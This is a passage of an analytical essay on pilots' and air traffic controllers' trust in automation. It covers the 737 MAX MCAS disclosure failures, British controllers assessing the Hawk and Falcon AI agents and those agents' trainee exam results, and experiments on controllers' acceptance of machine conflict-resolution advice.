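The FAA deleted a mention of MCAS from a draft of its directive. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the role of MCAS in the crash had still been unclear, and that a name missing from pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving on its own. These are reasonable grounds for keeping emergency instructions short, but the name was missing from the manuals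 only because the FAA had let Boeing remove it.

Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. The cues differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which slowed diagnosis. Endsley thought the long list of symptoms did little to help pilots identify an MCAS failure. The directive also did not explain how MCAS used the sensor, and the FAA did not require training on it.

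Pilots' unions objected. Dan Carey, then president of the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, told Congress in June 2019 that Boeing had made a "huge error of omission". The Southwest pilots' union sued Boeing that October. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, said the company had tried to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without adding unhelpful details. Another Boeing executive, John Hamilton, conceded at a congressional hearing that "pilots do want more information" and promised to put it in the manuals.

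### Design, information and assumptions

Withholding information was only one of the failures. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, and Euronews (2019) mentions problems with maintenance as well as design and training. A refurbished vane on the aircraft was out of calibration, and tests before or during installation could have caught the fault.

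Poor design made that fault far more dangerous. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single vane could affect MCAS. The following June, after a test pilot struggled to trim against repeated MCAS activations, another engineer asked about faulty readings. A colleague replied, "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately", but MCAS kept operating on both accident flights.

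Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker, with protections that did not depend on the pilot having read about the system. It used at least two sensors, had less power over the stabiliser and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could also deactivate MCAS by pulling back on the controls.

Boeing justified the design partly with **unrealistic assumptions about pilots**. It assumed that a crew would recognise unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser and respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. An international review panel later found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but the House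 Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had not covered how crews would respond when a failed vane set off several other warnings at once. The pilots on the two accident flights, and on an earlier Lion Air flight with the same problem, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Pilots' lack of information about the system made those assumptions even less realistic. When a Boeing engineer reported the 2012 simulator results, he asked whether pilots would react quickly enough given "pilot training/knowledge" of the system. If not, he suggested, Boeing should treat the failure as catastrophic and design for that. Boeing later assumed that pilots would respond quickly, but removed information that might have helped them do so.

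### Would telling pilots have been enough?

The earlier Lion Air flight landed safely, although Boeing had not yet told pilots in general about MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed four months after Boeing had described the system to airlines. Disclosure was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a crew to survive the failure. Three flights are too few to show how much disclosure would have improved a crew's chances.

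Investigators disagree about what caused the second crash. The Ethiopian report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a faulty angle-of-attack reading. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the crew's performance played an even greater role. American and French investigators published separate comments, which Flightradar24 calls a highly unusual step.

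The NTSB commented that the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation was misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every airline flying the 737 MAX. That does not show how well the airlines' pilots understood it, and pilots were not required to practise the failure in a simulator.

The crew seems to have known the main step. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019, they used the cutout switches but could not move the stabiliser by hand. MCAS activated again shortly before the crash. A better explanation might have led them to act sooner, when the aircraft was easier to control, but one broken vane could still have caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

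Telling the FAA more about MCAS during certification would probably have done more good than telling pilots about it later. The international review panel believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. Engineers could then have changed the design, rather than relying on informed pilots to try to compensate in flight.

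### The return to service and the effect on trust

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA allowed it to fly again on condition that airlines installed new software and revised their manuals. MCAS now compares both vanes and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Pilots can also overcome it with the control column alone. The FAA also required every aircraft to have a working alert for disagreement between the vanes, and pilots to complete simulator training before flying the MAX.

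These changes addressed both the design and what pilots knew, so even a clear recovery in pilots' trust would not show which had restored it.

There is little direct evidence that the crashes changed pilots' attitudes to AI. The surveys by EASA and by Miller and colleagues took place years afterwards, and there are no comparable results from before 2018. The unions' testimony and lawsuit show anger at Boeing, which is different from distrust of automation in general. A pilot could lose faith in the manufacturer's manuals and still be happy with the autopilot.

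The MAX case may still have an indirect effect, by raising the doubts about motives that Lee and See describe. When an airline offers a new AI system, pilots might first want to know what the manufacturer has not told them. This concern may be relevant to unions' later demands about AI. The inference is plausible, but confirming it would require a study of pilots' reasons for accepting or rejecting AI.

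## British controllers judging AI agents

In Project Bluebird, a British research programme, air traffic controllers have watched two AI agents handle simulated traffic, with part of the agents' reasoning shown on screen. The controllers often concluded that the agents were not good enough. This may have been an accurate judgement rather than a trust problem, since both agents have also failed an exam for trainee controllers.

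Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, which runs much of the UK's air traffic control, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI. Its AI agents issue clearances, the instructions that tell a pilot to change height, heading or speed. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that today's tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but leave the controller to work out what to do about them.

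Each controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with height limits. In the sectors that concern Bluebird, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers in neighbouring sectors also agree where and at what height each aircraft will cross between them, an agreement called a coordination.

### Hawk and Falcon

In November 2026, Procter, De Ath and colleagues reported in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* how controllers had assessed two of the agents.

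Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, talking to instructors and studying training materials. The main rules keep aircraft apart. Others are meant to shorten each aircraft's route and cut the time it spends below its cruising height. Hawk chooses each clearance without planning later ones.

Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points with a height at each one. It searches for paths that are safe and efficient and that end at the agreed exit, using an evolutionary algorithm that generates variations, keeps the better ones and repeats. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first finds the most efficient path for it and identifies the aircraft in the way. It then adds any aircraft in the way of those, and optimises all their paths together.

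Neither agent learned its behaviour from data. Hawk has more in common with TCAS than with a neural network, so controllers' reactions to it are weak evidence of how they would treat a system that learned its own logic. The project has also built agents that learn. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) mentions "black box" agents that use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error over many simulated hours.

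### What the controllers saw and said

After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose to display the relevant aircraft and the agent's plan. Relevant aircraft are those that limit what the agent can safely do with a particular flight, and coloured circles marked them on the radar picture. Falcon's plan appeared as magenta lines. Hawk had no such plan, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a scrolling list of its clearances.

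The researchers divide transparency into "explainability", meaning how an agent reaches a decision, and "interpretability", meaning why it does so. The relevant aircraft mainly served explainability, and the plans served interpretability.

Controllers thought aloud as they watched each agent run a simulated sector. The researchers analysed the comments under three themes: whether the agent had identified the right aircraft, whether its clearances made sense given those aircraft, and how transparency was related to trust. The paper calls its findings preliminary. It does not report how many controllers took part, how long they watched, or any trust scores.

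The displays helped controllers judge the agents to some extent. Controllers could compare the circled aircraft with the ones they themselves would have worried about, and when these differed, they could often see what had gone wrong. They generally found Hawk easy to follow. Falcon was harder because it showed its planned actions for many flights at once. One controller saw "pluses and minuses to both" and said Falcon's display was "a lot to interpret".

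Hawk was easy to interpret, but that did not make it trustworthy. Controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and repeated faults worsened their opinion. One said that when an agent fails to act early on a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative", and then it does the same thing again. An agent could handle every aircraft safely and still lose controllers' trust by controlling in a way they considered poor.

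Hawk makes simpler decisions than Falcon and had less to show on screen, so the study's comparison cannot separate the effect of the agent from the effect of a crowded screen. A better display might make Falcon's plans much easier to read.

### A 12-knot catch-up

In one exercise, a faster aircraft was following a slower one, which the controllers called TomJet. Hawk marked TomJet as relevant because the faster aircraft might catch up. The controllers disagreed, and one called the 12-knot difference in speed "basically nothing".

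A closing speed of 12 knots is 12 nautical miles an hour, or one mile every five minutes. If both aircraft stay at the same height and keep their speeds, the time before they break the 5-mile minimum is:

**Minutes left = (current gap in miles − 5) × 5**

| Current gap | Time until the gap is 5 miles |
|---|---|
| 6 miles | 5 minutes |
| 8 miles | 15 minutes |
| 10 miles | 25 minutes |
| 20 miles | 75 minutes |

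*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), which describes another Bluebird agent, gives 15 minutes as a typical time to look ahead in a sector. The catch-up would not matter within that time if the gap were more than 8 miles, but Hawk would have been right to treat it as a problem if the gap were 6 miles. The paper does not give the gap, but the controllers could see it on the radar, and their comment makes sense only if it was fairly large.

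An agent that treats TomJet as an obstacle might turn or hold back another aircraft unnecessarily. Still, the circle around TomJet was useful because it let the controllers see what the agent had flagged and dismiss it.

The display was less helpful with another flight, AKK8. Hawk kept giving it headings to fly when, in the controllers' view, it could have gone back to following its own route. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," one said, and called this "over controlling".

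Controllers have a professional reason to object to keeping aircraft on headings. After safety, they aim for orderliness (giving as few instructions as possible) and for getting aircraft through the sector quickly. Keeping an aircraft on headings creates more work for the controller and the pilot, because a controller eventually has to tell the pilot to rejoin the route.

### How controllers trust their tools and each other

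Controllers already work with imperfect tools. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report observing two British operations rooms and some simulator training. They also held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. Their method, ethnography, involves watching people work and asking about what they do, in order to notice habits they take for granted.

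One controller said that at least half the conflicts a detection tool pointed out for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that the skill was in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but had learned to be careful in certain situations after being "caught out". In Procter's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (Stuff, 2026), a third controller recalled how nervous colleagues were when an automated conflict alert first arrived. They soon gained confidence in it and learned the few situations in which it was wrong. The controller estimated that it was right "98% of the time, or whatever they are".

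These numbers are impressions, possibly of different tools, and neither source compares them with a log. The controllers seem to know where a tool goes wrong better than they know its overall accuracy. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowing the tool's "trust contours", after the lines on a map. The contours mark out where the tool deserves more or less trust. This is close to what Lee and See mean by resolution.

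Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms often lead people to abandon a warning system. These controllers instead kept using the tool and learned to filter its output, which suggests that an AI agent could be useful without always being right. But someone who gets used to dismissing alerts may eventually dismiss a real one, and the ethnography includes no count of how often this happens.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers decide when to believe a tool. They draw on awkward cases they remember, including ones they have heard about from colleagues, and on what they know about how the tool works. They also compare its output with that of other tools. They are trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

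Controllers belong to a watch, a group that shares the same shifts, and get to know how the others work. A controller working with a familiar, experienced colleague may leave some agreements implicit and take shortcuts that save time and fuel, but becomes more formal and spells out intentions with someone newly qualified. The two can still work together because both trust the training and tests that qualify a person to control a particular sector.

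The two researchers use the term "trust architecture" for trust in colleagues, in the institution that trains and qualifies them, and in tools, together with the habits that keep each of these up to date. Some habits are informal, such as swapping tips and observing how others use the equipment, and different watches use the same tools differently. On this view, one good explanation of an AI system at its launch would achieve little unless controllers also had chances to check it, compare notes and change their minds.

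The evidence for this is detailed, but it comes from twelve controllers in one country, who cannot represent the profession. The researchers also did not test whether watches that share more knowledge have fewer incidents. Their account of how trust develops is better supported than their claim that these practices keep air traffic safe.

An AI agent could disrupt how controllers monitor colleagues and compare tools. A controller can see when a colleague is overloaded and adjust to help, but might not know what the equivalent of overload would be for an agent. Comparing the agent with the conflict alert is also less useful if both get their predictions from the same source, since both could be wrong together.

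Procter and Rouncefield distinguish between an agent that recommends clearances to a controller and one that runs the sector under a controller's supervision, which would give the controller less practice. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification for a sector, whereas EASA's loss-of-skill scenario involves only one real intervention a year. The researchers suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work. They also want training to cover an agent's methods and limits, so that controllers do not have to discover all its weaknesses on the job.

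### The agents' exam results

When controllers work with someone they barely know, they can rely on that person's qualifications, but Hawk and Falcon have none. NATS tested both on an adapted version of its first practical exams for trainees, which come at the end of a five-month basic course. A human who passes moves on to more advanced training and is still a long way from controlling real aircraft.

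The exam consisted of three 30-minute simulations that the developers had not seen. Instructors watched each run and wrote a report on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination. They did not assess radio communication or human factors, which trainees also have to pass. A separate assessor then read the reports and gave the final grades. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every area. Carvell and colleagues report the results below, where "pass" stands for a satisfactory grade in that area and "fail" for an unsatisfactory one:

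| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The safety grades were low even though the assessors' comments say that both agents kept the aircraft apart. Instructors also expect a controller to issue clearances that remain safe if no further instruction gets through, a pilot responds slowly or the wind changes. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and "six examples of failures to ensure separation".

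This stricter standard is sensible for such a short test. An agent that lost separation at random once an hour on average, an appalling rate, would still have a 22% chance of getting through 90 minutes without an error.

Hawk seems to have been too cautious in some places and not cautious enough in others. It treated a slow catch-up behind TomJet as a concern, but in the exam it issued clearances that depended on things going as expected. The controllers may have watched a different version of Hawk from the one that took the exam, since Procter and colleagues do not say which version they used. If the pattern is real, making Hawk more cautious in every situation would not fix it.

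Between the two exams, the developers changed Hawk's rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. The assessor took this as evidence of forward planning when grading Hawk, but it still has no plan beyond its next clearance. A controller who sees it make a sensible first move might assume it has already planned the second, and so trust it too much.

Some of the failures may be fairly easy to fix. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the trade association for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up in real time. Cannon blames processing power for that agent's failure and thinks its underlying design is sound. Even so, a controller working with the slow version would be right to distrust its long-term planning.

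### Was the low trust correct?

The exam results suggest that the controllers had grounds for their distrust and were not simply resisting AI. They had specific complaints, and instructors separately found serious faults in the same two agents. The displays were useful partly because they gave controllers good reasons to reject the agents. A successful NATS campaign to reassure controllers would have led them to trust agents that were not yet safe enough, so improving the agents would be a better remedy.

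However, the instructors and controllers share a profession and its ideas of good technique, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. Carvell and colleagues think Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling partly because experts helped shape Hawk's solutions, which made them easier to recognise. Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Some of its plans could therefore be good but unfamiliar, and both groups might mark them down. Researchers have studied this problem in earlier tests of machine advice on conflicts.

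NATS checked whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven of them scored each of 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls the agreement strong, though "moderate" would be fairer. Instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees. This is reassuring about the method but does not rule out a shared bias against machines, because instructors who were all equally hard on the agents would still agree with each other.

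The controllers in the November 2026 study also had no traffic of their own to handle and were there to comment on what they saw. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people catch far more automation failures when monitoring is their only task. A busy controller might miss what these controllers noticed, and accept a clearance that they would have criticised.

The simulated setting adds some uncertainty, although the simulator is fairly realistic. When Pepper and colleagues replayed 31 training exercises in it, average errors in aircraft position stayed well below 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested these limits and thought that smaller errors would barely affect the conflicts between aircraft.

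Controllers have sometimes doubted the simulation as well as the agent. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe earlier trials in which an agent handled recorded traffic over London while controllers ran the sector above it. Some of the feedback was that sectors had the wrong shape or that aircraft arrived from places they never would in real life.

The biggest gap is that nobody has compared the controllers' trust with the agents' errors. The exam counted faults but did not measure trust, and the November 2026 study, which collected controllers' opinions, did not count faults. Controllers also could not accept or reject anything, so the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are unknown. Even if their overall opinion of the agents was right, given the choice they might still have rejected many good clearances or missed some dangerous ones.

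A fairly simple experiment could test whether the circles and magenta lines help controllers tell good clearances from bad ones. Researchers could show controllers a recording with or without these displays, pause it before each clearance takes effect, and ask whether they would accept the clearance. They could then compare the answers with the judgement of a separate panel and with what happened to the aircraft afterwards. Researchers have already run experiments on explanations with pilots.

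According to Karp and Iannotta, NATS planned trials for 2026 in which an agent would receive live traffic data but send its instructions only to digital copies of the aircraft. The team intended to compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. Such trials could provide a much longer record of the agent's mistakes in realistic traffic without putting anyone at risk. To learn about calibration, the researchers would also have to ask controllers which of the agent's clearances they would have accepted.

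## Controllers' acceptance of machine advice on aircraft conflicts

Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than the required minimum distance unless someone intervenes. A controller can resolve the conflict by changing an aircraft's heading, height or speed. Researchers have spent years developing software to suggest such changes, but controllers have often rejected it. Westin (2017) suggests in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, that this is partly because the software solves conflicts differently from how controllers would. The British controllers may have marked down some of Falcon's plans for the same reason.

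To test this idea, researchers need advice they know is safe. They can then see whether controllers accept it more often when it matches the controllers' own habits.

### One conflict, four safe solutions

Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north at the same height, both at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute). Each is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in five minutes. The controller could turn A to the right so that it passes behind B, or turn B to the left so that it passes behind A. Ignoring wind and the time it takes to turn, the result is the same:

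**Closest distance = current distance × sin(half the angle of the turn)**

The aircraft are 56.6 miles apart at the start. A 10-degree turn would bring them within 4.9 miles of each other, just inside the 5-mile minimum, while a 15-degree turn would keep them 7.4 miles apart. At least two other instructions would also achieve 7.4 miles:

| Instruction | Closest distance | Time until they are closest |
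|---|---|---|
| Turn A right 15°, behind B | 7.4 miles | 4.4 minutes |
| Turn B left 15°, behind A | 7.4 miles | 4.4 minutes |
| Turn B right 15°, in front of A | 7.4 miles | 5.8 minutes |
| Turn both right 7.5° | 7.4 miles | 5.0 minutes |

The geometry favours neither of the first two. International right-of-way rules would make A give way because B is on its right, but Westin reports that controllers often disregard these rules when choosing. Many like to turn one aircraft behind the other because the pair then needs little further monitoring. Others prefer to turn both slightly, which shares the delay. If controllers send B in front of A, they have to watch the pair for longer.

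An algorithm chooses the solution that scores best on measures its designers selected, such as extra distance or fuel. Controllers may care more about keeping their workload down and about whether a solution will still work if something changes. A controller who was about to turn one aircraft might therefore reject a safe suggestion to turn the other, because checking it takes effort and they already have a solution.

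When the advice matches the controller's own solution, the controller will probably assume that the machine reasoned the same way. This may be wrong, since different methods can lead to the same heading.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

In the European project MUFASA, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst asked whether controllers would accept a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Nobody could build such a machine, so the researchers used a fake one.

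Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Three weeks later they worked with an "automated" adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half a colleague's different but workable one. To disguise the replays, the researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed the exit points. Borst, Westin and Hilburn had done the same in pilot trials, reported in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* (2012). The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

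Each scenario lasted two minutes, at four times normal speed, and contained one planned conflict. All the aircraft stayed at the same height, so only changes of heading and speed were possible. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it, and then rated how much they agreed with it. Westin reports these results:

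| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Controllers also accepted 74.6% of advice in heavy traffic but 57.0% in light traffic, so workload mattered about as much as familiarity. The researchers suspected that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice, so haste rather than trust may explain part of the higher acceptance.

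In some trials the advice took effect automatically after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it, and in others only if the controller accepted it. The researchers found no difference between the two, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so they rarely saw the advice take effect automatically.

The colleagues' solutions may also have been slightly worse on average. If 12 of the 16 controllers solved a conflict one way, the contrasting advice for those 12 had to come from the other four, so unusual solutions would appear more often as a colleague's advice than as a controller's own. Westin acknowledges that the layout of the conflicts could have made some solutions better than others, for example by keeping the detour short. Some of the 18-point gap in acceptance could therefore be due to controllers correctly judging which solutions were better, rather than preferring familiar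 ones.

### Why controllers rejected themselves

Controllers rejected their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases, or 25%. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 cases, a minor difference. Westin's total of 512 pieces of advice, or 32 for each controller, is harder to reconcile with the procedure, which Westin describes as only 16 runs each.

Controllers may have rejected the advice because they distrusted automation, however well its advice matched their own solutions. They may also have disliked taking advice from anyone, failed to understand the advice from the display, or not solved the same conflict the same way every time. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to separate these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a study of 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

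The best evidence was for inconsistency in the controllers' own decisions. Each controller resolved the same disguised right-angle conflict four times. Seven always turned one aircraft behind the other, four always turned one in front, and three did each twice. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers had recognisable styles but varied the details, so a replay could easily differ from what they wanted to do that day.

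The controllers also described their own habits inaccurately. Seven always chose a solution that sent one particular aircraft behind the other, but in a questionnaire nobody said they preferred this, and four said they preferred the reverse. Designers therefore could not personalise an adviser simply by asking controllers what they liked.

To test for bias against machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, leaving too few rejections to compare the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own solutions, although the solutions were identical. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so the high acceptance rate did not prove that they agreed with the advice.

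The nine trainees tried two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for every possible speed at once. The trainees found the second version easier to understand, but it made no difference to how often they accepted advice. They accepted 78% of advice that matched their own style and 67% of advice that did not. There were only 36 pieces of advice in total, so the gap was just two acceptances, and it was not statistically significant.

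Another possibility is that controllers had learned something between the two sessions. They rejected their own solutions faster than their colleagues' (6.0 seconds against 7.2). Westin suggests that they remembered some of their own as poor, in which case rejecting those would have been good judgement.

### MAHALO: personal fit and transparency

MUFASA gave controllers recorded advice, whereas its successor, MAHALO, used machine learning and also varied how much of the reasoning controllers could see. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyse the data from 32 of them.

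Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that offered three kinds of advice. "Personal" advice imitated the individual controller. "Group" advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. "Optimal" advice came from an algorithm tuned by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of controllers' preferences.

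The personal advice was less sophisticated than planned. Training a network on one person's few solutions did not work well enough, so the researchers built each personal model from patterns they found in that controller's solutions. Most controllers' solutions varied too much for these patterns to be very reliable.

The advice appeared as a line showing the new heading, as a line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or as both of these with a written explanation. The explanation included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw two conflicts nine times each, once for every combination of advice and display. Their agreement ratings did not follow one pattern:

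| Trial | Passing distance in the optimal advice | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 miles | Higher for optimal than for personal or group |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 miles | Higher for personal and optimal than for group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 miles | Higher for personal and group than for optimal |

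Personal advice beat optimal advice in only one of the four trials and lost to it in another, so the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable is too strong. "Optimal" also meant something different in each country. The Italian version gave its advice early and let the aircraft pass fairly close together, while the Swedish version usually gave it later and kept them much further apart. Controllers may have been responding to this timing and spacing more than to personal fit.

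Transparency had no overall effect on any measure, and the trend was towards less favourable responses when controllers saw more. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped controllers notice that the advice aimed for a different distance from the one they preferred. If so, transparency served its purpose, as it did when Hawk's display helped the British controllers spot its faults.

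The researchers then split the controllers by how closely their usual passing distance matched the optimal advice. Those with a closer match tended to respond more favourably. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest explanation, the median controller in that group left the passing distance unchanged, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles. But the design allowed 84 such comparisons, of which 11 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. Passing distance is a plausible reason for disagreement, but a new experiment should test it directly.

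The trials also show that acceptance is hard to define. Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees or change it more substantially. Only the Swedish controllers could reject it. A small adjustment might mean that a controller trusted the advice and was refining it, or that they had looked at it and disagreed.

### ARTIMATION: explaining the algorithm

The ARTIMATION project focused on explanations. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested advice from a genetic algorithm, a kind of search similar to Falcon's. Their 21 participants included instructors, former controllers and students near the end of their training. The abstract and method section differ on whether there were ten experts and 11 students or the reverse, but the results fit 11 experts.

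Participants watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds, then had up to a minute to study a proposed solution. They saw it in one of three forms:

- **Plain solution:** the new flight paths, the instructions to give and the order in which to give them
- **Heat map:** the same solution with green and red areas showing which paths the algorithm had found safe or unsafe
- **Storyboard:** a sequence of pictures that explained the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest safe moment to act

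All 11 experts preferred the plain solution to the heat map and the storyboard, saying it was simpler and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also wanted to use it in future, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Participants found the plain solution easier to understand than the storyboard, but trust did not differ significantly between the three displays.

The explanations did not seem to help experts understand how the algorithm had produced its advice. On a five-point scale, experts rated their understanding at 4.0 for the plain solution, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard. These differences were not statistically significant, and self-rated understanding may be wrong.

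Among experts, an index that the researchers used to measure instinctive acceptance from brain recordings was highest for the storyboard. This was only a statistical trend (p = 0.088), so it is weak evidence against a unanimous stated preference.

The designs were probably part of the problem. The heat map covered other information on the radar, and the storyboard took a long time to read. A short explanation of why the algorithm had turned one aircraft and not another might have worked better. Experts said they would need more training on the algorithm before trusting it. Many participants thought detailed explanations would be more useful in training or planning than during live control.

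Experts tended to compare the machine's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better. Students were more open to it, and some began to doubt their own solution when the machine's was different. Their higher trust would help when the machine was right, but it could also make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

### False alerts and experienced controllers

In these experiments, controllers used an unfamiliar advisory tool in a simulator. Conflict alerts provide evidence from a tool that controllers already know and use in real work. If too many alerts are false, controllers might start ignoring the true ones, which researchers call the "cry-wolf" effect.

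Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar records from five American centres. They examined 497 alerts and noted whether each was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft changed its path, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Of the alerts, 47% were false. Yet at centres with more false alerts, controllers did not miss more true ones or respond to them later, and aircraft did not lose separation more often.

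This fits what British controllers said about filtering out false alerts. However, a comparison of five centres could easily miss a moderate effect, and the centres may have differed in traffic or staffing. False alerts can also be far more common. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace were false, so a controller who assumed that every alert was false would have been right more than 99% of the time.

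Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared, because they were watching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup. The absence of a cry-wolf effect therefore does not prove that they trusted the alert. This habit also makes it hard to count ignored alerts. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, most alerts received no response, but many were very brief, and controllers who did not respond may still have noticed the danger.

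An unnecessary alert leaves the controller in charge, whereas an unnecessary intervention by a fighter jet's automatic system takes control away from the pilot. Controllers can therefore tolerate many false alerts as long as they keep checking the traffic themselves. If an AI agent did the checking, they might not be able to tell which of its warnings to believe.

### Should the machine imitate its user?

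The case for imitation is strongest when a tool is new. Controllers will not trust a tool until they have used it, but they may not use it until they trust it. Familiar advice could break this deadlock, and MUFASA suggests that controllers would also respond to it about a second faster. Westin and colleagues propose starting with close imitation and gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

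Controllers may learn little from advice that copies their own solutions. Westin accepts that such advice would not necessarily be better than those solutions, and expects the benefit to come from controllers being willing to use the system at all. But if the advice never improves on what they would have done, the main gains are in speed and effort.

An aid that imitated a controller would also copy the controller's mistakes. If the aid in the invented storm example were a perfect copy, both would be wrong in the same 15 cases out of 100, so neither could correct the other. Because the aid would always agree, the controller would probably become more confident without becoming more accurate.

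Westin raises the ethical problem that personalised systems can win trust regardless of how well they perform. MAHALO's vocabulary makes it easy to mistake agreement with the user for good performance. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls a system "Perfect AI" when it is both transparent and close to the user's own strategy, and describes it as "doing the right thing", although a close match shows only that the system is doing what the user would have done.

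Personalised advice could also hinder teamwork. Controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, which is easier if they solve problems in similar ways. For this reason, Westin considers cockpits, where crews follow standard procedures, less suitable for personalised automation.

None of these experiments shows how serious the danger is. MUFASA used only workable solutions, so it could reveal reluctance to accept safe advice but not over-reliance on unsafe advice. A follow-up could include some unsafe solutions, half of them in the controller's own style, and compare how many of each kind the controller caught. If controllers missed more of those in their own style, imitating that style would be increasing acceptance but reducing safety.

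A sensible compromise would be to let controllers' preferences decide only between solutions that are about equally good. The MAHALO researchers suggest letting controllers adjust a setting such as passing distance while the algorithm optimises the rest. A newer European project, JARVIS, is testing related ideas. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, describes a trial in which eight controllers worked with conflict detection alone, with added advice from an AI trained on controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgement. The organisers said it was too early to give results.

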